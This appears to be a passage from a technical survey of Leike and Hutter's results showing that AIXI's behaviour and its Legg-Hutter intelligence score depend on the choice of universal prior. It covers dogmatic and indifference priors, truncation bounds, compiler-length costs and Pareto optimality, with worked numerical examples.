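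Environments A and B from the worked example in the first section illustrate the choice of ε. The agent acts for two steps, left is better in A, right is better in B, and both start with weight 1/2. Let π be "always go right". Under this mixture, π is worth 0.5 at the start, 0.625 after a first reward of 1, and 0.375 after a first reward of 0. The lowest of these values is 0.375, so ε = 0.3 is low enough. The designer gives the punishing environment a share of 1/1.3, or about 77 per cent, which leaves about 23 per cent for A and B together.

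Without the punishing environment, an agent that went right and received 0 would switch to left, which is worth 0.625 at that point. With it, left is worth only 0.625 · 0.3/1.3, or about 0.14, while right is still worth 0.375, so the agent goes right again. If A is the true environment, the agent's value is 0.25, the same as π's. Without the punishing environment, its value would have been 0.4375 after the same first action.

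### Policies that no program can carry out

The finite-lifetime corollary covers every deterministic policy, including uncomputable ones. Consider a policy that goes left at step t if the t-th computer program eventually halts, and right if it doesn't. No algorithm can follow this policy forever, because no algorithm solves the halting problem. But if the agent lives for 100 steps, the policy amounts to a list of 100 actions, and some program prints that list.

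The same is true of any deterministic policy π. Over a lifetime of m steps, only its actions after finitely many histories matter, and a program can store them in a table. Let π̃ be the policy that follows the table for m steps and then repeats some fixed action. This policy is computable, so the designer can build the punishing environment for it, and it matches π throughout the agent's lifetime. There may be no way to work out the table's entries, but the corollary is only that a suitable mixture exists.

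AIXI itself is an example of this. No algorithm can compute AIXI's policy for a given mixture, but over a finite lifetime a second mixture can lead AIXI to take the same actions.

### A mixture under which every policy is optimal

Leike and Hutter give a different way to make AIXI follow any policy over a finite lifetime. They construct an *indifference prior*, under which all actions always have equal value. Every policy then maximises value, so every policy is an AIXI for this one mixture.

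Suppose first that there are two actions, written 0 and 1. Take an ordinary universal machine U, and define a new machine U′ whose programs all begin with a key s of m bits, followed by a program p for U:

U′(sp, a) = U(p, a xor s)

Xor flips an action wherever the key has a 1 and leaves it alone wherever the key has a 0. So U′ runs p as U would, except that p receives a scrambled version of the agent's actions through step m. U′ is still universal, since with a key of all zeros it runs any program for U unchanged.

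Each key has the same weight, 2^(−m). For any two action sequences a and b, every key s has a partner key, s xor a xor b, that turns b into the same sequence that s turns a into. The programs that print a given series of percepts in response to a therefore have the same total weight as those that print it in response to b. Under the resulting mixture, the first m percepts are independent of the first m actions. Later rewards don't count, so every policy has the same value.

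For example, suppose the lifetime is one step and a program for U gives a reward of 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1. On U′ this program has two equally weighted versions, one for each key, and the second swaps the rewards. Each action therefore has an expected reward of 1/2. With more than two actions, the key shifts each action cyclically instead of flipping it, and the rest of the proof is the same.

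Experience doesn't break the ties. A percept at step t can depend on the key bits up to step t but not on later ones, so after any history the agent still assigns probability 1/2 to each value of the next key bit. If action 0 has yielded a reward of 1 twenty times in a row, AIXI may expect a high reward from it at the next step, but it expects the same reward from action 1.

*On the Computability of AIXI* notes that AIXI is not uniquely defined, because more than one policy can be optimal. Such ties are normally a minor issue, but under the indifference prior the tie-breaking rule determines everything the agent does. One rule makes the agent always take action 0, another makes it follow the worst policy for the true environment, and a third makes it choose actions by flipping coins.

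The indifference prior does not satisfy the emulation claim, which requires every AIXI for the chosen mixture to match π, because it makes every policy an AIXI and most policies differ from π. Its result is weaker than the corollary in this respect, but stronger in that the designer does not need to know π and even stochastic policies qualify as AIXIs.

The construction is also more fragile because the key has a fixed length. If U′ stays the same but the agent's life is extended beyond m steps, the later actions have their usual effects and the ties disappear. Leike and Hutter regard U′ as unnatural. One oddity is that it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

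### What agreement for k steps guarantees

If rewards have positive weight forever, the number of histories is infinite, and there may be no positive ε below π's value on all of them. The way around this is to copy π only for a while. Leike and Hutter take the necessary lemma from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis. If two policies π₁ and π₂ take the same actions for the first k steps, then in every environment ν

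|V(π₁, ν) − V(π₂, ν)| ≤ Γₖ₊₁ / Γ₁

The right side is the discount weight that remains after step k, as a fraction of the total.

The proof splits each policy's discounted reward into the part up to step k and the part after it. The first parts have the same expected value because both policies take the same actions in the same environment, so each series of percepts has the same probability under both. The second parts can differ, but each reward is between 0 and 1, so for either policy the second part is between 0 and Γₖ₊₁. The expected totals therefore differ by at most Γₖ₊₁, and dividing by Γ₁ to normalize them shows that the values differ by at most Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁.

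The bound can't be improved. Suppose the two policies first disagree at step k + 1, after some history h. Consider an environment that replays the percepts in h, then gives reward 1 at every step from k + 1 onward if the agent takes π₁'s action at step k + 1, and reward 0 at every step otherwise. The two policies earn the same rewards for the first k steps, after which π₁ earns 1 per step and the other policy earns 0. Their values therefore differ by exactly Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁.

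The lemma also bounds how much the choice of policy matters under the indifference prior when the agent lives forever. With a key of k bits, the first k percepts don't depend on the agent's actions, so the values of any two policies under that mixture differ by at most Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁. Every policy is therefore nearly optimal. But AIXI must choose an exactly optimal action, so small differences in what it expects after step k can determine its actions from the first step onward.

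### From a tolerance to a mixture

The emulation claim allowed AIXI's value to differ from π's by up to a tolerance, written here as τ to distinguish it from the threshold ε in the dogmatic prior. The designer chooses three things in order.

We first choose k, the number of steps to copy, large enough that Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁ is below τ. Such a k always exists because the discount weights have a finite sum, so their tail shrinks to zero.

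Finitely many histories have fewer than k steps, and π's value under ξ is positive after each of them, so the designer can then set ε, again below the smallest of these values.

The last step is to build the dogmatic prior for π with this ε. Every AIXI for the new mixture takes the same first k actions as π, so by the lemma its value is within τ of π's in every environment, including uncomputable ones. Leike and Hutter derive this result directly from the theorem on dogmatic priors, and it completes the proof of the emulation claim.

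The number of steps depends only on the discount function and the tolerance. Under geometric discounting with a fixed discount factor γ, the fraction of the total discount weight left after k steps is γ^k. For a discount whose horizon grows, *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) lists the weights 1/(t(t + 1)). These sum to 1/t from step t onward, so the fraction left after the first k steps is 1/(k + 1).

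| Discount weights | Steps for a tolerance of 0.01 | Steps for a tolerance of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 459 | 688 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Equal weights for a lifetime of 1,000 steps | 991 | 1,000 |

(For the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the fraction is exactly 0.01 after 99 steps, and the corollary needs it to be strictly smaller.)

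Making the tolerance ten times stricter requires only 50% more steps under geometric discounting, but ten times as many with the weights 1/(t(t + 1)). Hutter also lists a discount that requires far more steps than either, because its tail shrinks only as fast as 1 divided by the logarithm of the time. The corollary still holds for this discount, but if the tail at step t is exactly 1/log₂(t + 1), AIXI has to copy π for more than 2^100 − 2 steps, or about 10^30, to meet a tolerance of 0.01.

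### How small the threshold has to be

The original mixture keeps a share of only ε/(1+ε) in the new mixture, so the new mixture becomes more lopsided as ε shrinks. We therefore want to know how low π's value under ξ can fall in the first k steps, assuming that ξ weights environments by program length.

The environment that replays a history and then pays 1 forever gives a simple estimate. Its program has to list the percepts in the history. With |E| possible percepts, each takes log₂|E| bits, so a history of k steps takes about k · log₂|E| bits, plus some smaller terms for marking where the history ends and for the instructions. The prior weight of this environment is therefore about

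2^(−k · log₂|E|)

The environment gave probability 1 to every percept in the history, so its posterior weight is at least its prior weight. Every policy has value 1 in that environment from then on. After any history of up to k steps, π's value under ξ is therefore at least about the prior weight, and an ε slightly below that is enough. With two possible percepts and 44 steps, the prior weight is 2^(−44), or about 6 × 10^(−14).

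This estimate is safe but far too pessimistic for long histories, because it uses only the replaying environment's prior weight. A long and complicated history removes most of the weight from the other environments, which raises the replaying environment's posterior weight.

A different environment gives a much better estimate. For each number j, let one environment produce percepts with the same probabilities as ξ for j steps and then pay 1 forever. It belongs to the class for the same reason that the punishing environment does. After any history of j steps, it has given the percepts the same probability as ξ did, so its posterior weight equals its prior weight. Its program needs a fixed set of instructions for imitating ξ, plus the number j, and no list of percepts. A simple code that marks its own end can write any number from 1 to k in at most 2 · log₂ k + 1 bits, rounding the logarithm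 down. (The histories have between 0 and k − 1 steps, so the code writes j + 1.)

| Steps to copy (k) | ε from replaying the history, two percepts | ε from imitating ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 6 × 10^(−14) | 1/2,048 |
| 459 | 7 × 10^(−139) | 1/131,072 |
| 4,603 | 2 × 10^(−1386) | 1/33,554,432 |

Both columns leave out a constant factor. In the second column, this factor depends on the number of bits needed to encode the instructions for imitating ξ on the chosen machine. That number could be large, but the factor doesn't grow with k. With the simple code, ε shrinks roughly as 1/k². More efficient codes bring this close to 1/k, apart from logarithmic factors.

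The threat therefore doesn't need to become astronomically more credible as the agent looks further ahead. When the number of steps increases a hundredfold, from 44 to about 4,600, the second estimate of ε falls by a factor of about 16,000, while the first falls by more than a thousand orders of magnitude.

Both estimates hold for every policy, because the environments they rely on give reward 1 whatever the agent does. For a given discount, tolerance and original mixture, the same k and ε work for all policies, and only the punishing environment has to change with the policy.

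These are also worst cases, because ε has to be low enough for every possible run of percepts, including dozens of zero rewards in a row. A designer who cares only about environments in which π does well can use a much milder prior. If π's value under ξ never falls below 0.3 in those environments, any ε under 0.3 is low enough.

### What happens after the copied steps

The discounted corollary concerns value from the start of the agent's life. From a later history, AIXI and π can have completely different values.

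Take an environment μ that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows π and reward 1 forever from the first departure. If π is computable, so is μ, and every universal mixture gives μ some positive weight w. Suppose that AIXI, with any such mixture, followed π forever in μ. It would receive only zero rewards. Leike's thesis proves that a mixture's forecast of a policy's value converges to the true value while the agent follows that policy, so AIXI's forecast for π would converge to 0. But μ assigns probability 1 to every zero, so its weight would stay at least w, and departing from π would always have a forecast value of at least w. The forecast for π would eventually fall below w, and AIXI would depart.

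So AIXI departs at some step t. From then on, its value in μ is 1 and the value of π is 0.

The departure can also lose all later reward. Consider a second environment that also gives a reward of 0 up to step t, but then gives 1 forever if the agent is still following π and 0 forever if it departs. AIXI receives the same zeros as before, so it departs at the same step. It gets no reward from then on, while π would have received full reward.

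Measured from the start of life, the two values differ by Γₜ/Γ₁ in both environments. With γ = 0.9 and a departure at step 45, the difference is about 0.0097, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. A dogmatic prior can postpone the departure, which makes the difference as small as the designer likes. But the difference is never zero if Γₜ is positive for every t. So for a computable policy π and an infinite lifetime, no universal mixture makes AIXI's value exactly equal to π's in every environment, and the tolerance in the corollary is unavoidable.

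Leike makes the related point that a policy whose value is exactly optimal at the start takes optimal actions after every history it can reach, while one that is only nearly optimal at the start may do badly later.

### Policies that flip coins

Both corollaries need π to be deterministic. In the HeavenHell pair, a deterministic AIXI misses the value of a coin-flipping policy by one half. Every universal mixture has at least one deterministic AIXI, because *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that a deterministic optimal policy exists when the discount weights are summable.

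The size of the error depends on how random the policy is. If π goes left with probability p, the value of a deterministic agent that goes left differs from π's by 1 − p in both environments, and the value of one that goes right differs by p. When π goes left 99 per cent of the time, the agent that goes left is therefore off by only 0.01. The error can be much larger if π picks evenly among ten first actions and each of ten environments rewards a different one. π's value is then 0.1 in every environment, while a deterministic agent gets 1 in one of them, an error of 0.9.

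Replacing the coin with a computable sequence that looks random doesn't help, because the class contains environments that compute the same sequence and punish or reward the agent for following it. In the HeavenHell pair, the agent also still has to make one definite first choice.

A designer could, however, move the randomness out of the agent by making all of π's random choices for the first k steps in advance, one for each history, using π's probabilities. The designer would then build the dogmatic prior for the resulting table of definite actions. Averaged over the designer's random choices, the agent's value is within the tolerance of π's value in every environment. In the HeavenHell pair, the designer would toss a coin to choose between an AIXI that goes left and one that goes right. The average over many such agents matches the coin-flipping policy, though no individual agent does.

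### Storing AIXI's first actions in a table

The truncation lemma also implies that a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's value. The policy stores a table of AIXI's actions for every possible history in the first k steps, then repeats any fixed action. It agrees with AIXI for k steps, so their values differ by at most Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁ in every environment. No algorithm can compute AIXI's action for arbitrary histories, but for a given k the table is finite, so some program contains it.

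The same table removes the computability requirement from the discounted corollary, even when the agent lives forever. If a deterministic policy π is uncomputable, the designer can store its first k actions in a table and build the dogmatic prior for the table instead. AIXI then takes the same first k actions as π, and its value is within the tolerance. If π is computable, the punishing environment can also keep threatening to punish deviations from π after step k, whereas with a table it can only enforce whatever fixed action the designer chose for those later steps.

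Leike and Hutter state the general result as a density theorem. For any value that some policy attains in a given universal mixture, there are computable policies whose values in that mixture are arbitrarily close to it. This includes the highest value, which AIXI attains and no computable policy does.

Deterministic policies can leave gaps in the range between the lowest and highest values. In the mixture that gives 0.999 of its weight to an environment where the first action fixes the reward, they score either above 0.999 or below 0.001. A stochastic policy can attain any value in the range by tossing a suitably weighted coin at the start to choose between following AIXI and following a policy that minimises reward. In his thesis, Leike extends the density theorem to stochastic policies. He replaces the definite actions in the policy's table with action probabilities, rounded because a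 table can't hold arbitrary real numbers, and shows that computable policies come close to every value in the range.

The tables are enormous for all but the shortest horizons. The agent's own past actions follow from the table, so it needs one entry for each possible run of percepts before each action. With two percepts and 44 steps, that makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^43 = 2^44 − 1

or about 1.8 × 10^13 entries. If there are also only two actions, each entry is a single bit and the table takes up about 2.2 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. With 256 possible percepts, so that the agent receives one byte per step, the table for the same 44 steps has about 4 × 10^103 entries. With two percepts and γ = 0.99, which requires 459 steps, it has about 1.5 × 10^138.

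## Measuring the bias in the mixture and trying to rule it out

The dogmatic and indifference priors look contrived, so an obvious response is to forbid them. That requires measuring how contrived a prior is. Leike and Hutter do this by counting the bits needed to translate between the universal machine behind a bad prior and an ordinary universal machine.

### Compiler length

The invariance theorem relies on a compiler, a fixed string of bits that makes machine U run any program for machine V that comes after it. If K_U(V) is the length of the shortest such compiler, then U's mixture assigns any series of percepts at least 2^(−K_U(V)) times the probability that V's mixture assigns it.

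Simulating one universal machine on another can take far more bits in one direction than in the other. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a simple universal machine and a string of a million coin flips. He then defines a bad machine that prints this string when given the single bit 0, and otherwise drops a leading 1 and runs the rest on the simple machine. Simulating the simple machine on the bad one takes one extra bit, while the reverse takes about a million because the compiler has to contain the string. The chance that random input produces the string rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) on the simple machine to more than 1/2 on the bad one.

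Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for the machines that define their two priors. Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on the ordinary machine U.

| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on U | Bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π and threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

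K(U) and the constants do not depend on the policy, so the length of a dogmatic machine's description varies only with the lengths of π and ε. A policy such as "always take the first action" has a very short program. Its dogmatic prior is therefore far easier to describe than Müller's bad machine.

The overhead in the reverse direction is even smaller, at 7 bits for ε = 0.01. A variant of the 2015 construction achieves this. The machine reads the first seven bits of its program, and if all seven are 0, it runs the rest on U. Otherwise it runs the rest on U only while the agent follows π, and once the agent departs, it outputs the zero-reward percept forever. Random input begins with seven zeros once in 128 times, so the branch that punishes departures has 127/128 of the weight. Departing from π is then worth at most 1/128, or about 0.0078.

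A seven-bit compiler raises the limit on a predictor's wrong guesses by seven, but the same compiler can prevent AIXI from ever exploring.

Leike's thesis adds a third bad machine, designed to disable a computable approximation of AIXI. Every program for U runs on this machine unchanged, so its reverse cost is 0 bits and no limit on the reverse cost could exclude it.

### How the cost grows with the number of steps

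A threshold of 0.01 is low enough for any policy that reliably earns a few per cent of full reward. To make AIXI copy π after every possible run of percepts, including long runs of zeros, the designer needs a lower threshold. The previous section estimated this lower threshold using an environment that imitates ξ for a while and then gives reward 1 forever. The middle column below shows those estimates in bits.

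| Steps (k) | Reverse cost of a dogmatic prior that covers every history | Reverse cost of the indifference prior for a lifetime of k steps |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | about 11 bits | 44 bits |
| 459 | about 17 bits | 459 bits |
| 4,603 | about 25 bits | 4,603 bits |

The middle column leaves out a constant, the length of the instructions for imitating ξ. Even so, the number of bits grows at very different rates for the two priors. A limit of 100 bits on the reverse cost would exclude this construction of the indifference prior for every lifetime above 100 steps. If the constant is below about 75 bits, the same limit would still allow dogmatic priors for lifetimes of thousands of steps.

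### Seven bits of bias in ordinary tasks

Leike and Hutter asked whether AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction, bandit problems and Markov decision processes. Without further assumptions about the prior, they could not answer yes for any of the three, and the seven-bit machine shows why.

An agent that copies the policy π, which predicts only every third bit correctly, can still learn the sequence. If its observations include the bits, it comes to forecast them accurately but keeps giving answers that it expects to be wrong.

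The agent does not have to be very far-sighted for this to happen. Under geometric discounting, π's value is lowest just after a correct guess, when two wrong ones come next. It is then

γ² / (1 + γ + γ²)

With γ = 0.9, this is about 0.30. With γ = 0.1, where the next reward carries 90 per cent of the remaining weight, it is about 0.009, which is still above 1/128. Once ξ predicts these rewards accurately, the threat determines how both agents act.

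As explained earlier, an agent with a horizon of one step departs from π when π is about to guess wrong, because it has almost nothing to lose. Under the seven-bit prior, guessing the other bit has an expected reward of almost 1/128 once ξ predicts a reward of 1 for correct guesses. This is more than the agent expects from following π, so it guesses the other bit.

The agent can escape this way only if π's next reward is sometimes almost certainly zero. In a bandit problem, suppose π always pulls an arm that pays 0.3 on average, while another arm pays 0.9. The agent expects 0.3 from the next pull of the first arm and at most 1/128 from departing from π, so even with a horizon of one step it never tries the better arm and loses an average of 0.6 per pull.

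In a Markov decision process, the agent can get stuck in a loop. For example, a robot might circle through 25 squares, only one of which gives a reward, of 1. With γ = 0.9, the value of staying in the loop is lowest just after the robot collects the reward, at about 0.0086. This is still above 1/128, so the robot keeps circling even if a square just outside the loop would give a reward of 1 at every step.

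Bayesian agents with growing horizons are safe from this if they consider only ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can always return to any situation. Leike stresses that the growing horizon is essential. If the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in this class. The agent can still return to any situation after a punishment that lasts 44 steps, but with γ = 0.9 those steps carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight.

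### Requiring short compilers

Hutter suggested choosing a machine with a short compiler on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter consider requiring a short compiler in the other direction too, to limit the bias anyone can introduce by giving very short programs to strange environments. They object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. If the seven-bit dogmatic machine is the reference, it passes the test with a zero-bit compiler, and the ordinary machine passes with a seven-bit compiler.

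Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the limit would have to be extremely strict. In the construction above, a reverse cost of b bits leaves the ordinary mixture a share of 2^(−b), so if departing from π is worth u under that mixture, it is worth u/2^b to the agent. With b = 1, the agent prefers an arm that yields 0.5 to one that the ordinary mixture expects to yield 0.9, because it values the second at only 0.45. Each further bit doubles the factor by which an option's value can exceed that of π without the agent choosing it. A limit on the forward cost doesn't help much either, since it excludes complicated policies and leaves the simple bad ones.

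### Letting the machines vote

Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. In his example the bad machine is hard to emulate, and he hoped this would be true of unnatural machines in general. He therefore considered a random walk over universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit and becomes the machine it now emulates. The walk is restricted to machines that are still universal. If it settled into a stationary distribution, the long-run share of time spent at each machine would not depend on the starting point and would be a natural weight for each machine.

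Müller proves that no such distribution exists. He constructs an infinite series of universal machines in which the i-th turns into the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i) after reading i bits. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at the first machine has at least a 28 per cent chance of moving along the series forever and never returning. He compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

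Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. But for each such set, consistently renaming the outputs gives another set with equally good properties, and Müller sees no way to choose between them. In his example, one description of a box of gas might list the particles' positions first and another their velocities, and a short string in one format may be long in the other. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail for this reason.

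That conclusion does not by itself rule out a safe AIXI, because Müller was looking for a unique set of probabilities, while a safe AIXI would only need a way to exclude the harmful priors. However, renaming matters more for agents than for strings. Percepts include rewards, so one possible renaming swaps reward 0 with reward 1 and turns a threat of hell into a promise of heaven.

Averaging over universal machines doesn't remove the bias either, because one must then choose the weights arbitrarily instead of the machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves, for sequence prediction, that mixtures of universal mixtures are the same class as universal mixtures. So with suitable weights, an average over all the machines can give the same prior as any single badly chosen one.

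*Realism about the external world* (2026) instead counts something as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. For AIXI, this standard would leave very little advice about what to do. The dogmatic construction can make any available first action the only optimal one, so no first action is optimal for every machine. AIXI's forecasts do become accurate for the policy it actually follows, whichever universal machine is used.

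### Symmetric priors and ordinary languages

Leike and Hutter mention "symmetric" priors, under which a policy that acts at random has a value of 1/2. One way to get this is to give each environment the same weight as its mirror image, where every reward r becomes 1 − r. This would rule out the simplest dogmatic prior. The mirror image of a threat is an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the agent departs from π. If ξ is itself symmetric, the agent can't tell the two apart while it follows π. Departing then has a value of about 1/2, so AIXI would depart from any policy whose value is clearly lower.

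A designer can get around the symmetry by linking the threats to early evidence. Suppose most of the prior weight is split equally between environments that give a reward of 1 at the first step and then punish departures from π, and their mirror images, which give a reward of 0 at the first step and then reward departures. A first reward of 1 rules out all the mirror images and leaves the threats in place, so the agent's symmetric prior becomes a dogmatic posterior after one step.

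Another suggestion is to base the prior on an ordinary programming language, such as C++, with nothing strange added. A plausible argument for this is that a program that punishes departures from π has to contain π as well as a description of the rest of the environment. If this adds 30 bits, the environment with the threat has about a billionth of the weight of the same environment without it. A program that rewards departures is also about as long as one that punishes them, so the two should roughly cancel out. An agent with this prior would therefore have no strong reason to obey any particular policy.

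But this is not a proof, and "ordinary" still needs a definition. Even a language without built-in threats can leave the agent too cautious to explore (see the section on learning with a fixed mixture).

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, offer a more principled version for prediction. They accept that almost any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity in some language, but propose favouring whatever is *accessible* from the observer's "information vantage point", which they model as a universal computer connected to all the data the observer already has. In their example, a program has a command line and a web connection. A short command can download an interpreter for any common language, so the choice of starting language matters little.

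They prove that another predictor can outperform this one only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data, up to a constant. The proof compares two predictors on the same sequence. Two agents that act differently generally see different data, and the theorem doesn't cover what an agent would have seen had it acted otherwise. Background information might still give AIXI good reasons to doubt a threat, but the prediction guarantee doesn't ensure that it will.

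### Teaching the agent before it acts

Operators could correct a bad prior with data instead of choosing a better one. They could override the agent's controls for a while, as in the "I am stupid" example, or supply a recorded history of someone else's actions and their results. AIXI can learn from either because its weights depend on which percepts followed which actions, not on who chose the actions.

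Leike's thesis contains a formal result that supports this idea. If a Bayesian agent watches another policy explore the environment thoroughly enough, it learns enough for its own policy to approach the best achievable value. Exploring until some step t and then letting the agent take over would therefore be enough. But t is difficult to choose because, as Leike points out, the agent cannot check whether it has explored enough without knowing the true environment.

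Human operators have the same problem. As discussed earlier, a prior can contain threats that begin only after the training period. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a related result for prediction problems. A learner that starts with no bias towards some possibilities over others learns nothing about the next problem, even from a complete record of many solved ones. A training phase therefore reduces how much the prior must supply, but the prior must still determine how the lessons carry over to new situations.

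Some beliefs also can't be tested safely. Suppose a prior gives high weight to a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone destroys the Sun. No ordinary training history counts against this belief, and refuting it would require destroying the Sun. Even harmless tests cover only one branch at a time. In the HeavenHell example, a recorded history that begins with left doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had gone right. Adding exploration to the agent itself, which a later section covers, also risks catastrophe.

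### What dependence on the prior means for AIXI

Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI was "completely and essentially uniquely defined", unlike Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open. Three years later, he and Leike concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine. In his thesis, Leike quotes an earlier statement by Hutter, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", and says the new results seriously challenge it.

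*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses less cautious language, describing the weighting of environments by simplicity as "not an arbitrary choice" but one motivated by first principles. However, it claims only that AIXI has the highest expected reward on average under the prior. The first principles support giving shorter programs more weight, but they don't determine which machine to use when measuring program length. The seven-bit dogmatic machine also gives shorter programs more weight.

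Defenders of AIXI accept the theorem but don't see it as an obstacle to the theory. They argue that no prior represents pure ignorance. A concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another, so choosing a language already builds in some knowledge. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) likewise argues that we don't want a universal agent to be completely unbiased. Defenders also argue that an agent that thinks an experiment will probably ruin it is right not to try it. If that belief is false, people can correct it by giving the agent suitable data.

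In some cases, a rational agent's choices clearly should depend on its prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence, and the only experiment that could decide between them would destroy the world if the first theory is true. Whether to run the experiment should depend on how probable the first theory is, and it would be reckless to require every agent to explore at some minimum rate.

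The defence is weaker for the priors that Leike and Hutter built. The threats in these priors don't encode knowledge about the world, since the designer can attach the same threat to any computable policy. Correcting the agent also requires someone who knows which of its beliefs are false and can safely produce the evidence. AIXI's definition allows both invented and well-informed priors, so any claim about how well AIXI will perform in a particular environment has to specify the prior.

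## Judging optimality scores that depend on the mixture

Theorists called AIXI optimal because of its scores on certain measures, and emulation changes how those scores should be interpreted. Legg-Hutter intelligence is a weighted average of a policy's value over all environments, and a suitable change of weights can move AIXI from the top of the scale almost to the bottom. Pareto optimality does not depend on weights, but it cannot distinguish AIXI from other policies because every policy is Pareto optimal.

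### Intelligence as average value

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed many informal definitions of intelligence into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

The sum runs over computable environments, with the program-length weights introduced earlier. Simple environments count for more because of Ockham's razor, which IQ tests also rely on. For example, a test-taker asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 next. By this measure IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions led to reward scores higher, because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment.

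The 2007 formula has no discount function. It admits only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, because Legg and Hutter did not want "a range of definitions that vary according to a free parameter". Leike and Hutter use discounted value instead and treat the prior as just such a parameter:

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

If the weights add up to 1, a policy's value in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the components, so its intelligence is its value in the mixture. AIXI maximises that value by definition, so it has the highest possible intelligence on its own mixture.

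Hutter calls the same property *balanced Pareto optimality*, meaning that no other policy has a higher weighted average value. So "AIXI is balanced Pareto optimal" and "AIXI has maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence" both restate the earlier claim about average value.

No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because every universal mixture includes one environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives a reward of 0. The policy that minimises expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister, has the lowest score. Scoring that low is as hard as scoring high, since replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns a maximiser into a minimiser.

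### An AIXI that scores near the minimum

Suppose we score agents on a mixture ξ. Leike and Hutter prove that for every ε > 0, there is another universal mixture whose AIXI scores within ε of the lowest possible score on ξ.

The dogmatic prior for a table of the reward minimiser's first k actions makes AIXI copy those actions. The truncation lemma then also limits the difference between AIXI's score and the minimiser's, because the mixture ξ is itself an environment. With γ = 0.9, copying 44 steps is enough to put AIXI within 0.01 of the minimum score.

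This AIXI still has the highest score of any policy on its own mixture. It acts as badly as it can by the examiner's standard because it expects hell if it does anything else.

### A mixture on which a given AIXI fails

We can also leave AIXI alone and change the examiner's mixture. Let a be the first action of AIXI with mixture ξ, and let ν be an environment that pays 0 forever after a and 1 forever after any other first action. The new scoring mixture is

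ξ′ = (1 − ε) · ν + ε · ξ

AIXI earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it scores at most ε. Every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε.

This requires only the mixing lemma, not a dogmatic prior. The examiner doesn't have to compute AIXI's policy either, because a program for ν contains just the name of one action. The same construction works against any deterministic policy. Leike's thesis states the result only for deterministic policies. The restriction matters because, with two actions available, an agent that picks its first action by flipping a fair coin earns half the reward in ν on average, whichever action ν punishes.

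The required bias is again only seven bits. If the seven-bit machine from the previous section simulates ν instead of punishing departures from a policy, AIXI scores at most 1/128, or about 0.008, while policies with a different first action score above 0.99.

### A mixture on which doing nothing is nearly best

For any computable deterministic policy π and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture under which π scores within ε of the maximum. The mixture that makes AIXI copy π has this property, as noted earlier. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that does nothing.

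On its own, this result is weaker than it sounds. If a mixture gives weight 1 − ε to an environment where the reward is always 1, every policy scores within ε of the maximum, because its actions don't affect the reward in that environment.

But a mixture can also favour doing nothing. Suppose it gives weight 1 − ε to an environment where the reward is 1 at each step as long as the agent has done nothing, and 0 forever once it acts. Doing nothing then scores at least 1 − ε, and any policy that acts at the first step scores at most ε. A dogmatic prior similarly favours π over other policies, but without raising π's score.

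### When one action decides the score

A policy's score can depend almost entirely on its first action, as in the Leike and Hutter mixture described in the opening section. That mixture gives weight 0.999 to a first-action trap and the remaining 0.001 to an ordinary mixture ξ. A policy with value V under ξ scores 0.999 + 0.001 · V if it starts with the good action α, and 0.001 · V if it starts with the bad action β.

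The values under ξ in this table are made up to show the effect.

| First action | Value under ξ | Score on the new mixture |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.6 | 0.9996 |
| α | 0.2 | 0.9992 |
| A fair coin decides | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| β | 0.9 | 0.0009 |

The policy with the highest value under ξ gets the lowest score, far below a policy that chooses its actions by coin flip. All of an agent's actions after the first can together change its score by less than 0.001.

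If the agent really faces the trap with probability 0.999, this ranking is correct, because almost nothing matters except the first action. We can't judge from the arithmetic whether 0.999 is a reasonable probability.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A criterion without weights would avoid this problem. A policy π is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Because every environment has positive weight, a policy that improved on AIXI in this way would have a higher weighted average, but AIXI already has the highest.

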